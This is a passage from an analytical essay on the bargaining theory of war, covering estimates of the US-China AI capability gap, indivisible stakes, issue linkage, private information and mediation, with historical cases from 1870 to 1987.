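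Other measurements give very different impressions. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. In April, Stanford University's AI Index had put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on another Artificial Analysis index. The article estimated that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington tightened limits on Chinese access to chips and American companies made it harder to train rival models on their systems' outputs.

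Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and found it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026), while the developer's own results implied about two. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A lead is hard to see on a test where every strong model scores near the maximum, and developers can choose which results to publish. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but it fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure harder to dismiss.

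The sources also disagree on the trend. CAISI's data showed the gap widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that Artificial Analysis had found it roughly constant. On hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, a smaller gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured for open-weight models through most of 2025. But in July the institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, found in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the newer Kimi K3 was significantly below the latest leading models. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability that month and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*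 (2026).

The evidence seems to best support a lag of three to eight months in public models, but this lag is a poor guide to q. Raschka notes that laboratories may have stronger models they have not released. Nobody knows how far off the finish line is, or whether a lead of a few months would decide anything.

Two governments can therefore reasonably read the same evidence differently. Suppose r = 0.07, D = 1 and g = 0. If both put A's chance of winning at 0.7, their minimums total 0.79 and a deal is possible. If A instead puts its own chance at 0.8, based on CAISI's figures, and B puts its own at 0.5, based on LiveBench, their minimums are about 0.67 and 0.40. These total 1.07, so the governments no longer see a zone of agreement.

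American officials may err in the opposite direction and underestimate their lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people in Washington keep seeing China as about to catch up even though it is consistently months behind on benchmarks. They cite China's electricity supply, for example, although its real constraint is a shortage of advanced chips. In the race model, this pessimism should make a deal easier to reach, because a state that doubts it will win has lower minimum terms and more reason to accept a mutual slowdown.

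In Washington, people use the same worry to argue for speed, because the debate is mostly about the United States slowing down alone. Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. An agreement binding both countries would remove this limit if both kept it. Without one, the United States would have to decide how large a lead was enough, and nobody Qian spoke to in Washington had a clear answer.

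## Stakes that cannot be split, and linked issues

In both the formula for war and the race model, two states can divide the stakes in any proportion. But some stakes cannot be divided. Spain can have only one king at a time, and only one country can be the sole leader in a technology.

### A throne for one

Suppose again that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. The zone of agreement runs from 0.50 to 0.75. If the prize is a throne, the only possible settlements are that A's candidate reigns (x = 1) or B's does (x = 0), and both lie outside the zone. A expects 0.50 from a war and B expects 0.25, so each would rather fight than go without the throne.

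This happens only when the damage from war is small compared with the value of the prize. B has a 0.40 chance of winning, so it would give up the throne peacefully if war would do it damage of 0.40 or more. A would do so if its damage would be 0.60 or more. A war between two nuclear powers could do them more damage than any throne is worth, so at least one side should be willing to yield.

Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because states can usually add something else to the deal. Before the age of nationalism, princes bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. In the example, A could take the throne and pay B for it. A can afford up to 0.50 and B needs at least 0.25, so both would do better with any payment between those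 amounts than with war. A would be wise to pay in instalments that stop if B attacks, because B could keep a single payment and still fight for the throne.

Leadership in AI might work in the same way, because the state that leads could share the gains with the other. In the first case of the race model, A needed at least 0.48 of the stakes and B at least 0.12. If only one state could lead and the other got nothing, B would rather race than let A lead. But if A gave B revenue or access to its systems worth between 0.12 and 0.52 of the stakes, both would do better than by racing.

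Fearon's main historical example is the Spanish throne, which Spain offered in June 1870 to Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern-Sigmaringen, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia. France objected. Fearon remarks that doubtless nobody thought of letting two rival candidates take turns, in alternate years or with three years for one and one for the other. The obstacle was political, because such a scheme would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home.

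But the throne was no longer in dispute when the war began. Leopold withdrew on July 12, a week before France declared war, and the French minister Ollivier proclaimed a bloodless victory, according to GlobalSecurity's *Franco-Prussian War*. The French ambassador then pressed Wilhelm to promise never again to approve a Hohenzollern candidate, according to the Prussian report in Bismarck's *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)*. Wilhelm replied that nobody could take on such an obligation for ever. Bismarck, his chancellor, wanted a war and gave the newspapers a shortened account that made the refusal look like a snub.

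France had therefore already got its way over the throne, and the remaining quarrel was about whether that result would last. This looks more like a commitment problem than a dispute over an indivisible prize. Bismarck's wish for a war was a further cause, unrelated to the throne. Fearon himself did not find the example wholly convincing.

### A lottery with the same odds as war

Powell argues that two sides can reach a deal even over something they cannot divide, such as a throne. A war over the throne is in effect a lottery that A wins six times in ten and B four times in ten, with heavy losses for both. They could keep the same odds without fighting by drawing one ball from a bag of six white balls for A and four black ones for B. If the throne is worth 1 to each side, A's average result rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and B's from 0.25 to 0.40, because each avoids its losses from fighting. In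 Powell's notation, A wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. The draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is more for both whenever d is above zero.

However many threats, offers and battles a war involves, A and B each have some probability of ending up with the prize, and the fighting destroys something. Drawing lots with the same probabilities would destroy nothing, but both states have to agree on the odds. If each is too optimistic about winning the war, they may find no lottery that both will accept, just as they may find no acceptable division of land.

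Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which two companies in a contract dispute will prefer to an expensive lawsuit if it gives them about the same chance of winning. Arbitration is useless if the loser can ignore the result and go to court anyway. States are in that position because a draw leaves the loser's army intact, whereas a war usually leaves its loser too weak to start again. If A wins the draw, B gets nothing by accepting the result and an average of 0.25 by fighting, so it fights. If B wins, A fights for its average of 0.50. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold the draw.

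The result of a draw can still hold if the winner gains power as well as the prize. Suppose the prize is a fortress and the winner moves in at once. The loser will accept the result if its chance of winning a later war is now no higher than its cost of fighting. B's chance must therefore fall from 0.40 to 0.15 or less, and A's from 0.60 to 0.10 or less.

Repeated draws can also work. Fearon mentions Mafia dons who apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Suppose a new prize of the same size comes up every round, and a side that rejects one result can expect to fight over every later prize. When B loses a draw, it gives up 0.25 now to keep a gain of 0.15 in each later round. It will honour the result if δ, the value today of 1 received a round later, is at least 0.625. A gives up 0.50 to keep a gain of 0.10 a round, so it needs a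 δ of about 0.83. Because δ falls as the time between prizes grows, repeated draws can work for construction contracts but not for thrones, which come up too rarely.

Powell has shown that an indivisible prize does not produce deadlock in the strict sense, because both sides prefer a draw for it to war, but the loser may still refuse to accept the result. If the same dispute is over land that the states can divide 60–40, B holds 0.40 and would expect only 0.25 from a war, so it keeps the agreement as long as the balance of power stays the same. After a draw for a throne, the loser has nothing. If the balance of power has not changed, the loser will accept the result only if it would have given up the throne without a draw. A single draw is therefore self-enforcing only when both sides would rather yield the whole prize than fight, and it then decides only which of them yields.

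So indivisibility still helps cause the failure, because it turns a promise that would have been easy to keep into one that the loser will break. Goddard (2010) similarly objects that rational choice theories assume the problem away and miss that indivisibility can be socially real even if it is not objectively real. Powell's version does lead to different advice, however. A mediator who thinks the prize is the obstacle will look for a way to divide it, while one who accepts Powell's argument will also look for an outside power that could make the loser respect the draw.

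### Leaders who would rather gamble

Powell treats leaders who like risk in the same way. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two leaders each value a share x at x squared. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting lowers each leader's satisfaction by 0.1. War is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. A certain share is worth at least that much only if x² ≥ 0.4, so x must be at least about 0.63. The two minimums add up to about 1.26, which is more than the whole, so no certain split will satisfy both leaders even though the land can be divided.

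Drawing lots for all the land without fighting would be worth 0.5 to each leader, more than the 0.4 from war. But the loser would get no land and could still get 0.4 by fighting. Giving the loser part of the land would not solve this, because the loser would need 0.63 of it to be kept from fighting, and the winner would fight rather than accept the remaining 0.37. If the cost of war to each leader rose to 0.25, war would be worth no more than half the land, and the two could split it evenly.

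Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many. But *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests that ordinary people also prefer to gamble in some situations. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often what they already have or believe to be theirs. They feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*. They also tend to take risks to escape a sure loss, but avoid similar risks when they stand to gain.

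Suppose two evenly matched states each believe that 0.6 of the land is rightfully theirs. A gain of g above that share is worth √g to either state, and a loss of l below it is worth −2√l. If the winner of a war takes all the land, victory is worth √0.4, or 0.63, and defeat is worth −2√0.6, or −1.55. With even odds, and 0.1 subtracted for the damage of fighting, war is worth −0.56. An even split leaves each state 0.1 short of the share it believes it is owed, which is worth −0.63, so both would rather fight. Each state insists on at least 0.52 of the land, and these minimums total 1.04, more than there is to divide.

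The states have no zone of agreement because their claims overlap and each will gamble to avoid a certain loss. Loss aversion alone would not have this effect. If losses counted double, in proportion to their size, each state would accept as little as 0.35, because it might lose everything in a war, while a state without loss aversion would hold out for 0.40. If each state regarded only half the land as its own, neither would lose anything in an even split, and both would prefer it to war.

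### How a prize comes to look indivisible

Surveyors can divide almost any land, so when people refuse to divide it, the reason must be what the land means to them. Three political scientists explain this differently. Hassner (2025), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, studies holy places such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, and Ayodhya in India, where competing Hindu and Muslim claims led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992. On his web page *holy places*, he argues that such sites are indivisible because of how believers experience the sacred. He expects rival groups to share only small folk sites, where little is at stake.

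Goddard blames political rhetoric, rather than ancient hatreds, for making territory hard to divide. Politicians in Jerusalem and Northern Ireland chose their arguments for a territory to win support. Some of those arguments tied them to followers who could not accept that the other side had any legitimate claim. A leader who has justified a claim in this way may be unable to accept half of the territory, even if he originally wanted only half.

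Toft argues in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* that a separatist dispute is likely to lead to war when neither the ethnic group nor the state will compromise. The group may see its homeland as inseparable from its identity, while the state fears that letting one region go will encourage others to leave. Her cases include Chechnya and Abkhazia, where wars broke out in the 1990s, and Tatarstan and Ajaria, where they did not. The state's fear is about its reputation and does not depend on any attachment to the land, so the state might accept a settlement that no other region could use as a precedent.

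The three accounts differ on how much can change. In Hassner's account, negotiators at a major shrine have to work within religious rules, though he also finds that religious authorities can reinterpret those rules, as in the hostage crisis at Mecca in 1979. Goddard's account implies that different rhetoric early on could have kept a compromise open. Powell, citing other work by Hassner, adds that a territory seems more indivisible the longer a dispute over it lasts, which suggests that early talks have a better chance. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, is also more hopeful than Hassner, based on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion.

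Some arrangements divide authority over a site instead of dividing the land. Breger (2021) suggests separating control of the Temple Mount into parts such as administration, access, prayer and security, but concedes that many Jews and Arabs believe they have to show who is in charge. *Governing the Sacred* (Perez 2024) lists five models for running contested sites. In one, the state provides security and cleaning but stays out of religious matters, as at Devil's Tower in Wyoming, which is sacred to about 20 Native American tribes. That model avoids the question of who owns the site in the eyes of God, but it needs a state whose authority the worshippers accept, and two states that both claim a site have no such authority above them.

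### What an offer of money does

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested the expectation that a side payment makes any compromise easier to accept. The participants were 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The study first separated people who merely opposed a compromise from "moral absolutists", who rejected it however great the benefit to their people. The absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

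Each participant then reacted to a hypothetical peace deal. A randomly chosen third saw a deal that required a painful compromise. Another third saw the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest saw it with a symbolic sacrifice by the other side. Each group took part in two such experiments, and one per group is shown here.

| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic sacrifice |
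|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel leaves 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for Israel from the United States, for 100 years | Palestinians drop their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year from Israel for each Palestinian family, for 10 years | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | $1 billion a year for Palestine from the United States and the EU, for 100 years | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |

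As bargaining theory predicts, the added benefit reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists. But it increased absolutists' anger and their support for violent resistance, even when the benefit was a life free of war and terrorism rather than money.

The symbolic sacrifices had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger or disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter of what they were. Among absolutist refugees, they roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Participants did not think the sacrifices made the deal more likely to succeed, so practical benefits do not explain the change.

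The absolutists did have minimum terms, but money could not meet them. Ginges and colleagues also quote interviews from 2006 that support this. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that talks about the right of return could begin once Israel apologized for 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Each man wanted a statement, which was also the concession the other side found hardest to make.

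The effect may extend beyond religion. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as saying that offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of this research, concludes that businesslike negotiation would probably fail in such conflicts. That goes further than the experiments can support, because they measured how members of the public reacted to imaginary deals. A government may be more willing to take the money than its citizens are, or may call a claim sacred to get a better price.

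### How linking issues opens or closes a zone

Two states can reach a deal by trading one issue for another even when they could not settle either issue alone. Suppose B has missiles near A's border and A controls a strait that B's ships need. The table shows how much each concession is worth to each state, with no deal worth 0.

| Concession | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| B removes the missiles | +5 | −2 |
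| A opens the strait | −3 | +6 |
| Both | +2 | +4 |

Neither state will make its concession for nothing, but both gain if B removes the missiles in exchange for A opening the strait. Linking the issues works here because each state gives up something that matters less to it than to the other, and neither issue has to be divisible. Chip exports could be linked in this way in talks on AI.

Loss aversion makes these trades harder. If A counts what it gives up double, the package is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to A, so A refuses. States may also hide how much they care about each issue. James Morrow, cited by Fearon, uses this to explain why states so often fail to link issues.

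In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) looked for packages of this kind in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In the spring of 2022 they asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace deals against the status quo. A deal could change or keep the current arrangement on each of eight issues, including settlements, water and prisoners, so there were 256 possible deals. They used the rankings to estimate how much each side valued each change, then added up the values for every deal. On average, both populations preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo.

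All 55 deals included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change that Israelis valued most. The deal with the highest joint gains combined this recognition with freedom of movement, open access to holy sites and a prisoner release, but left settlement building and the status of Jerusalem unchanged. Fewer than 30 deals passed the test among Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim, compared with 99 among other Israelis.

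The method assumes that people will trade one issue against another, which the absolutists in the earlier experiments refused to do. The eight issues also did not include the refugees' right of return, perhaps the hardest issue to trade. The data predate the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, so they cannot show that the zone still exists.

Linking issues can also prevent a deal that both sides would have accepted. Suppose B adds a demand that A stop work on missile defence, which would gain B 4 and leave A worse off by 5. The package is now worth −3 to A and 8 to B, so A turns it down. By insisting, B loses the 4 it could have had from the smaller deal. If a refusal ends the talks, B should insist only if it thinks A is more likely than not to accept.

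The Soviet Union made a similar demand at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to halve their long-range nuclear forces and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. But Gorbachev offered these cuts only if the United States also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative, its plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He wanted tests of the shield's space-based parts kept in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

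In February 1987, Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles from the package. That December, the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and it put no limits on missile defence. Moscow kept the long-range weapons tied to missile defence until 1989, and the treaty that reduced them followed only in 1991. This sequence suggests that the link had blocked a deal on intermediate-range missiles. It does not prove that the final deal was already available at Reykjavik, because the terms also changed. The Reykjavik proposal would have let each side keep 100 intermediate-range warheads outside Europe, while the 1987 treaty allowed none.

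## Hidden minimum terms and the reasons to bluff

A government that offers to trade missiles for a strait has to guess how much the other side values each. *Private information* is what one party knows about its own strength, costs or aims that its rival does not. Fearon asks why states should have to guess at all, when a mistake could mean a ruinous war and each could simply tell the other what it would fight for.

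But the answer also affects the terms. Suppose B would give up as much as 0.75 of the land to avoid a war. If A believed whatever B told it, B would do best to say that it would fight over anything above 0.50, and it would say the same if that were true. A can foresee this, so it learns nothing from the statement. Fearon proves this for a model in which B may announce its vital interests, without penalty, before A makes a demand. Unless A chooses among demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

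So ignorance leads to war only when something prevents governments from correcting it, and in Fearon's account that is the *incentive to misrepresent*. Both governments want to avoid a war, but they also want good terms. They sometimes have reason to stay silent rather than boast. For example, a state that reveals how it would win may lose the advantage of surprise.

### Two estimates of the same war

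Suppose A estimates its chance of winning at 0.8, while B estimates A's chance at 0.4. War would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. A therefore demands at least 0.70 of the land and B offers at most 0.55, so they find no division that both will accept. In general, this happens when A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than the combined cost of war, cA + cB, which is 0.25 here.

If A's true chance of winning is 0.6, any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 is better for both sides than war. A is then turning down 0.55 to fight a war worth 0.50, and B is turning down the 0.30 it would get under A's terms to fight a war worth 0.25.

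The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, an idea now known as *mutual optimism*. He attributed the disagreement largely to moods and national pride. Fearon separates three possible sources: emotion may distort the estimates, war may be too complicated for analysts to agree about, or each side may know things that the other does not. He argues that only the last fits a strict definition of rationality, because two fully rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an outcome, a principle he takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi.

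Private information alone does not explain why A and B fail to agree. A rational A that hears B's estimate of 0.4 should wonder what B knows. If they shared their private information, they would reach the same estimate and, whatever it was, see a zone of agreement 0.25 wide.

### Whether rational states can both be optimistic

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) used a dice game to argue that two rational sides cannot both be optimistic enough about winning to fight. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They decide at the same moment whether to bet on who has the higher number. If both bet, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody gains or loses.

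Alice has rolled a 4. Judging by her own roll alone, she would bet, since Bob's number is lower in three cases out of six and higher in only two. But Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4 or more, so if he is willing to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should he. That leaves only 5 and 6, and by the same argument they should decline with a 5. Two players who both hold a 6 would tie and lose the fee, so nobody ever bets. In the same way, a state that sees its rival ready to fight should infer that the rival is in a strong position and lower its own hopes.

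Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that the result comes from the rules of the game, which let either state call off the war and so impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their model, one state makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war. Suppose A makes the offer, with the same costs as before, and B has a 0.6 chance of winning if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong B needs at least 0.45 of the land and a weak one 0.15. An offer of 0.45 guarantees peace and leaves A with 0.55. An offer of 0.15 leaves A with 0.85 if B is weak, but leads to a war worth only 0.30 to A if B is strong. The low offer is better for A as long as it thinks the chance that B is strong is below about 55%.

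War then occurs only when A is confident that B is weak but B is actually strong. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism and conclude that it is necessary and sufficient for war in their model.

Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that only B has a secret here, and that A's "optimism" is about whether B will accept, not whether A would win. If A also has a secret, however small, mutual optimism and war no longer coincide exactly. They compare war to the light in an office shared by two students. The light may often be on when both are there, but either student can switch it on alone.

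Kirshner rejects a premise that all these authors share, that rational people with the same information will agree. His *Classical Realism in World Politics* (2023) sets an older realist tradition against what he calls the "hyper-rationalist" school of Fearon and his successors. In an article published in 2000, he had argued that equally informed experts routinely disagree about events as complicated as a war, without any of them being irrational. If he is right, A and B could exchange every secret and still hold to 0.8 and 0.4.

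Fearon finds such disagreements entirely plausible but attributes them to the limits of human reasoning, so this part of the dispute is partly about what "rational" means. It also matters in practice, because exchanging data could end a disagreement caused by secrets. If the two general staffs instead have different theories of how a new weapon will perform, more data may not help until somebody uses it. Kirshner's view seems stronger for weapons that have not been used in battle, and Fearon's for those that both sides have seen in use.

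### A demand that may be refused

Two states can also agree exactly on their chances of winning and still fight, because one does not know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose both put A's chance of winning at 0.5. War would subtract 0.1 from A's payoff. Only B knows how much war would subtract from its own payoff, and A considers every number from 0 to 0.4 equally likely. A makes a single demand, x, and B must accept it or fight.

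B gives in if x is no more than 0.5 plus its own cost. The chance that it does so is (0.9 − x)/0.4. If B fights, A gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A's average result is therefore

x × (0.9 − x)/0.4 + 0.4 × (x − 0.5)/0.4,

which is highest at x = 0.65. B refuses that demand whenever its cost is below 0.15, so war follows 37.5% of the time.

A could have ensured peace by demanding only 0.50, but the riskier demand of 0.65 is worth about 0.556 on average. A larger demand brings more if it succeeds but makes war more likely, which is known as the *risk–return trade-off*. At 0.65 the two effects balance. Demanding another 0.01 would give A 0.01 more in the 62.5% of cases where B gives in, but it would also turn a further 2.5% of cases into wars, each of which leaves A worse off by 0.25.

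Each of these wars has a zone of agreement, which runs from 0.40 to 0.50 plus B's cost and so is always at least 0.10 wide. Neither side miscalculated. A knew that its demand might lead to war and judged the risk worth taking.

If B's highest possible cost is C, and A's own cost, cA, is less than C, A's best demand is p + (C − cA)/2 and the chance of war is (C − cA)/(2C). That chance is 50% if war costs A nothing and zero if it costs A 0.4 or more. Better information also lowers the risk. If A knew that B's cost lay between 0.1 and 0.3, which leaves the average unchanged, A's best demand would be 0.60 and B would always accept.

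*War Is in the Error Term* argues that if war depends on what the participants could not know, historians trying to explain a particular war are like people trying to explain why a coin came up heads. In the example, an observer with all of A's information could predict that 37.5% of crises would end in war, but not which ones.

B can convince A of its resolve only by doing something that a less resolute state would not dare to do. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting forces abroad and making threats that would embarrass leaders at home if they backed down. Several of these are convincing because they raise the danger of war. A state may even fight over something minor so that others will not conclude that it dislikes fighting, which is one explanation of the American wars in Korea and Vietnam.

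### What no procedure can guarantee

Even a better procedure than a single take-it-or-leave-it demand may not remove the risk, as an example from ordinary trade shows. Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately know what a house is worth to them. Their values are independent, and the possible ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale makes sense. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can guarantee, without outside money, that the house is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

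A keen buyer will admit that he is keen only if the procedure leaves him at least as well off as pretending otherwise would. The seller needs a similar reward for admitting that she would accept a low price. Together, the two rewards exceed the gain from the sale. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $2,500 higher than the seller's. That loses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, though they are the ones with the smallest gains.

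*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, by Fey and Ramsay, points out one difference between war and a house sale: a buyer and seller may have no price that suits them both, but two states know from the start that some settlement is better for both than fighting. To find out how much this helps, Fey and Ramsay studied every bargaining procedure that lets either state reject the final terms and fight, including offers and counteroffers, arbitration and talks through a third party.

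The method rests on a result called the *revelation principle*. For any negotiation, however complicated, one can imagine a machine that produces the same outcomes. Each state privately tells the machine its secret, and the machine then produces the outcome that the negotiation would have reached between states with those secrets. If no state could gain by changing its strategy in the negotiation, none can gain by lying to the machine. So if no machine of this kind can guarantee peace, no negotiation can either.

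When the states know the odds of victory and hide only their costs of war, peace can be guaranteed. In the example above, an arbitrator could propose an even split, which A and every possible B would accept. But if each state's cost might be anything down to zero, any procedure that guarantees peace must give each state, on average, a share exactly equal to its chance of winning, however resolute it is. Greater resolve can get a state better terms only if there is some risk of war, because otherwise less resolute states would imitate it to get the same terms.

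A safe procedure may exist and still not be used, because A gets 0.50 from the even split and 0.556 from its own risky demand. In *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation*, Leventoğlu (2012) finds that when one state is powerful enough to choose the procedure and the hidden information is about costs, that state faces Fearon's trade-off whatever procedure it considers, and may well choose to risk war.

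Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, and matched states have even odds. A strong state that does not know its opponent's strength then expects to win 65% of the time. If war costs A 0.10 and B 0.15, a strong A needs 0.55 and a strong B needs 0.50, a total of 1.05. Weak states would settle for less, but if peace is certain they can claim to be strong at no risk. The procedure would therefore have to give every state as much as a strong one needs, which is impossible because there is only 1 to share.

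Fey and Ramsay prove that some procedure can guarantee peace if and only if the combined costs of war are at least as large as the amount by which the sum of the strongest states' expected chances of victory exceeds 1. In the example, this threshold is 0.30 and the costs are 0.25, so an outside power could close the gap by adding 0.05 to what the two states have to divide. If the costs of war are very low, the subsidy could approach the value of the whole prize.

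In an earlier draft of the same article, Fey and Ramsay (2009) also considered the case in which states know that war is wasteful but are uncertain what it is worth to either side. Every procedure then carries some risk of war. The best ones settle the disputes in which war would do the most damage but still allow some less damaging wars.

### What a mediator can add

A mediator between great powers usually cannot force a settlement on them and has no access to their secrets. Yet Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) find in *Mediation and Peace* that a good mediator can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator whose rulings are binding.

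In one model, war shrinks the prize, for example from 1 to 0.8. A strong state that fights a weak one gets 80% of what remains, or 0.64, and matched states get 0.40 each. If each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state expects 0.52 from war, so it will refuse an even split worth 0.50. If an even split were the only offer, war would follow unless both states were weak, which means in three cases out of four.

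An arbitrator asks each state in private whether it is weak or strong. If both say they are weak, each gets half. If only one says it is strong, that state gets about 60 percent. If both say they are strong, the arbitrator withdraws four times out of seven and they fight; otherwise each gets half. The threat of withdrawal deters weak states from lying, because a lie could lead to war with a strong state. The overall chance of war drops to one in seven.

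A mediator cannot copy this by offering a strong state 0.60, because the state would realize that its rival was weak and would fight for 0.64. Instead, when the rival is weak, the mediator offers the strong state 0.64 about 69% of the time and 0.50 the rest of the time, which also averages 0.60. A strong state that is offered 0.50 cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. Given the odds, it expects exactly 0.50 from fighting, so it has no reason to refuse.

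The scheme requires separate, confidential meetings, like Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy in the Middle East in the 1970s. It also requires a mediator who will really walk away, which is hard for someone whose job is to prevent a war. Hörner and colleagues concede that without this commitment mediation may do no better than direct talks. They also note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in shuttle diplomacy when states hide their costs of fighting rather than their strength.

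### Russia and Japan in 1904, and the warnings of July 1914

Before the Russo-Japanese War, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff told the imperial council on February 4, 1904 that the chances were even, provided Japan attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 90%, Russia's estimate of its own chances was 40 percentage points higher than Japan's. A gap that large would hide any settlement both sides preferred to war, unless their combined losses from war were at least 40% of the value of what was in dispute.

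Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War as his main example of hidden strength. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. It also knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army, which few foreigners had seen fight. The Tsar did not want a war in Asia, but he rejected repeated Japanese offers over Korea and Manchuria in 1903 because he thought Japan would not dare to attack.

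Japan could not correct him, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made victory less likely. But many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and it is hard to say how much of this came from Japanese secrecy and how much from prejudice. Britain, Japan's ally, judged the Japanese army more accurately.

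In the crisis of July 1914, the uncertainty was instead about resolve. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When reports came from London that Britain might join in, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that France and Britain would think Germany was bluffing and back Russia as a bluff of their own.

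Bethmann also hid his position, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor to the Social Democrats at home or to the British public. He avoided asking London directly what it would do and pretended to support a British plan for a conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, when Austria and Germany already found it hard to draw back. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer hold that German leaders wanted the war. If they are right, a believable warning from London would have mattered less.

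### Two naval conferences

At the Washington naval conference, which opened in November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed limiting Japan to 60% of the American tonnage in battleships and similar large warships. Japan said it needed 70%. American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. On November 28 Tokyo told its delegates to try for 65% if they could not get 70%, and to accept 60% if necessary, in return for a limit on fortifications in the Pacific.

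Hughes held to 60%, and Japan accepted it together with a freeze on new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States 525,000 tons of these ships and Japan 315,000, compared with the 367,500 Japan would have had at 70%. In the bargaining model's terms, the United States knew Japan's real minimum and could hold out for it without risking a breakdown. The telegrams may have changed less than this suggests, because Hughes had proposed 60% before he could have read them, but they removed his main reason to compromise at 65%.

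Both governments gained from a deal, but the side with better information got almost all the benefit of that information. Japan had good reason to hide its fallback position, and Yardley embarrassed its government by publishing the story in 1931.

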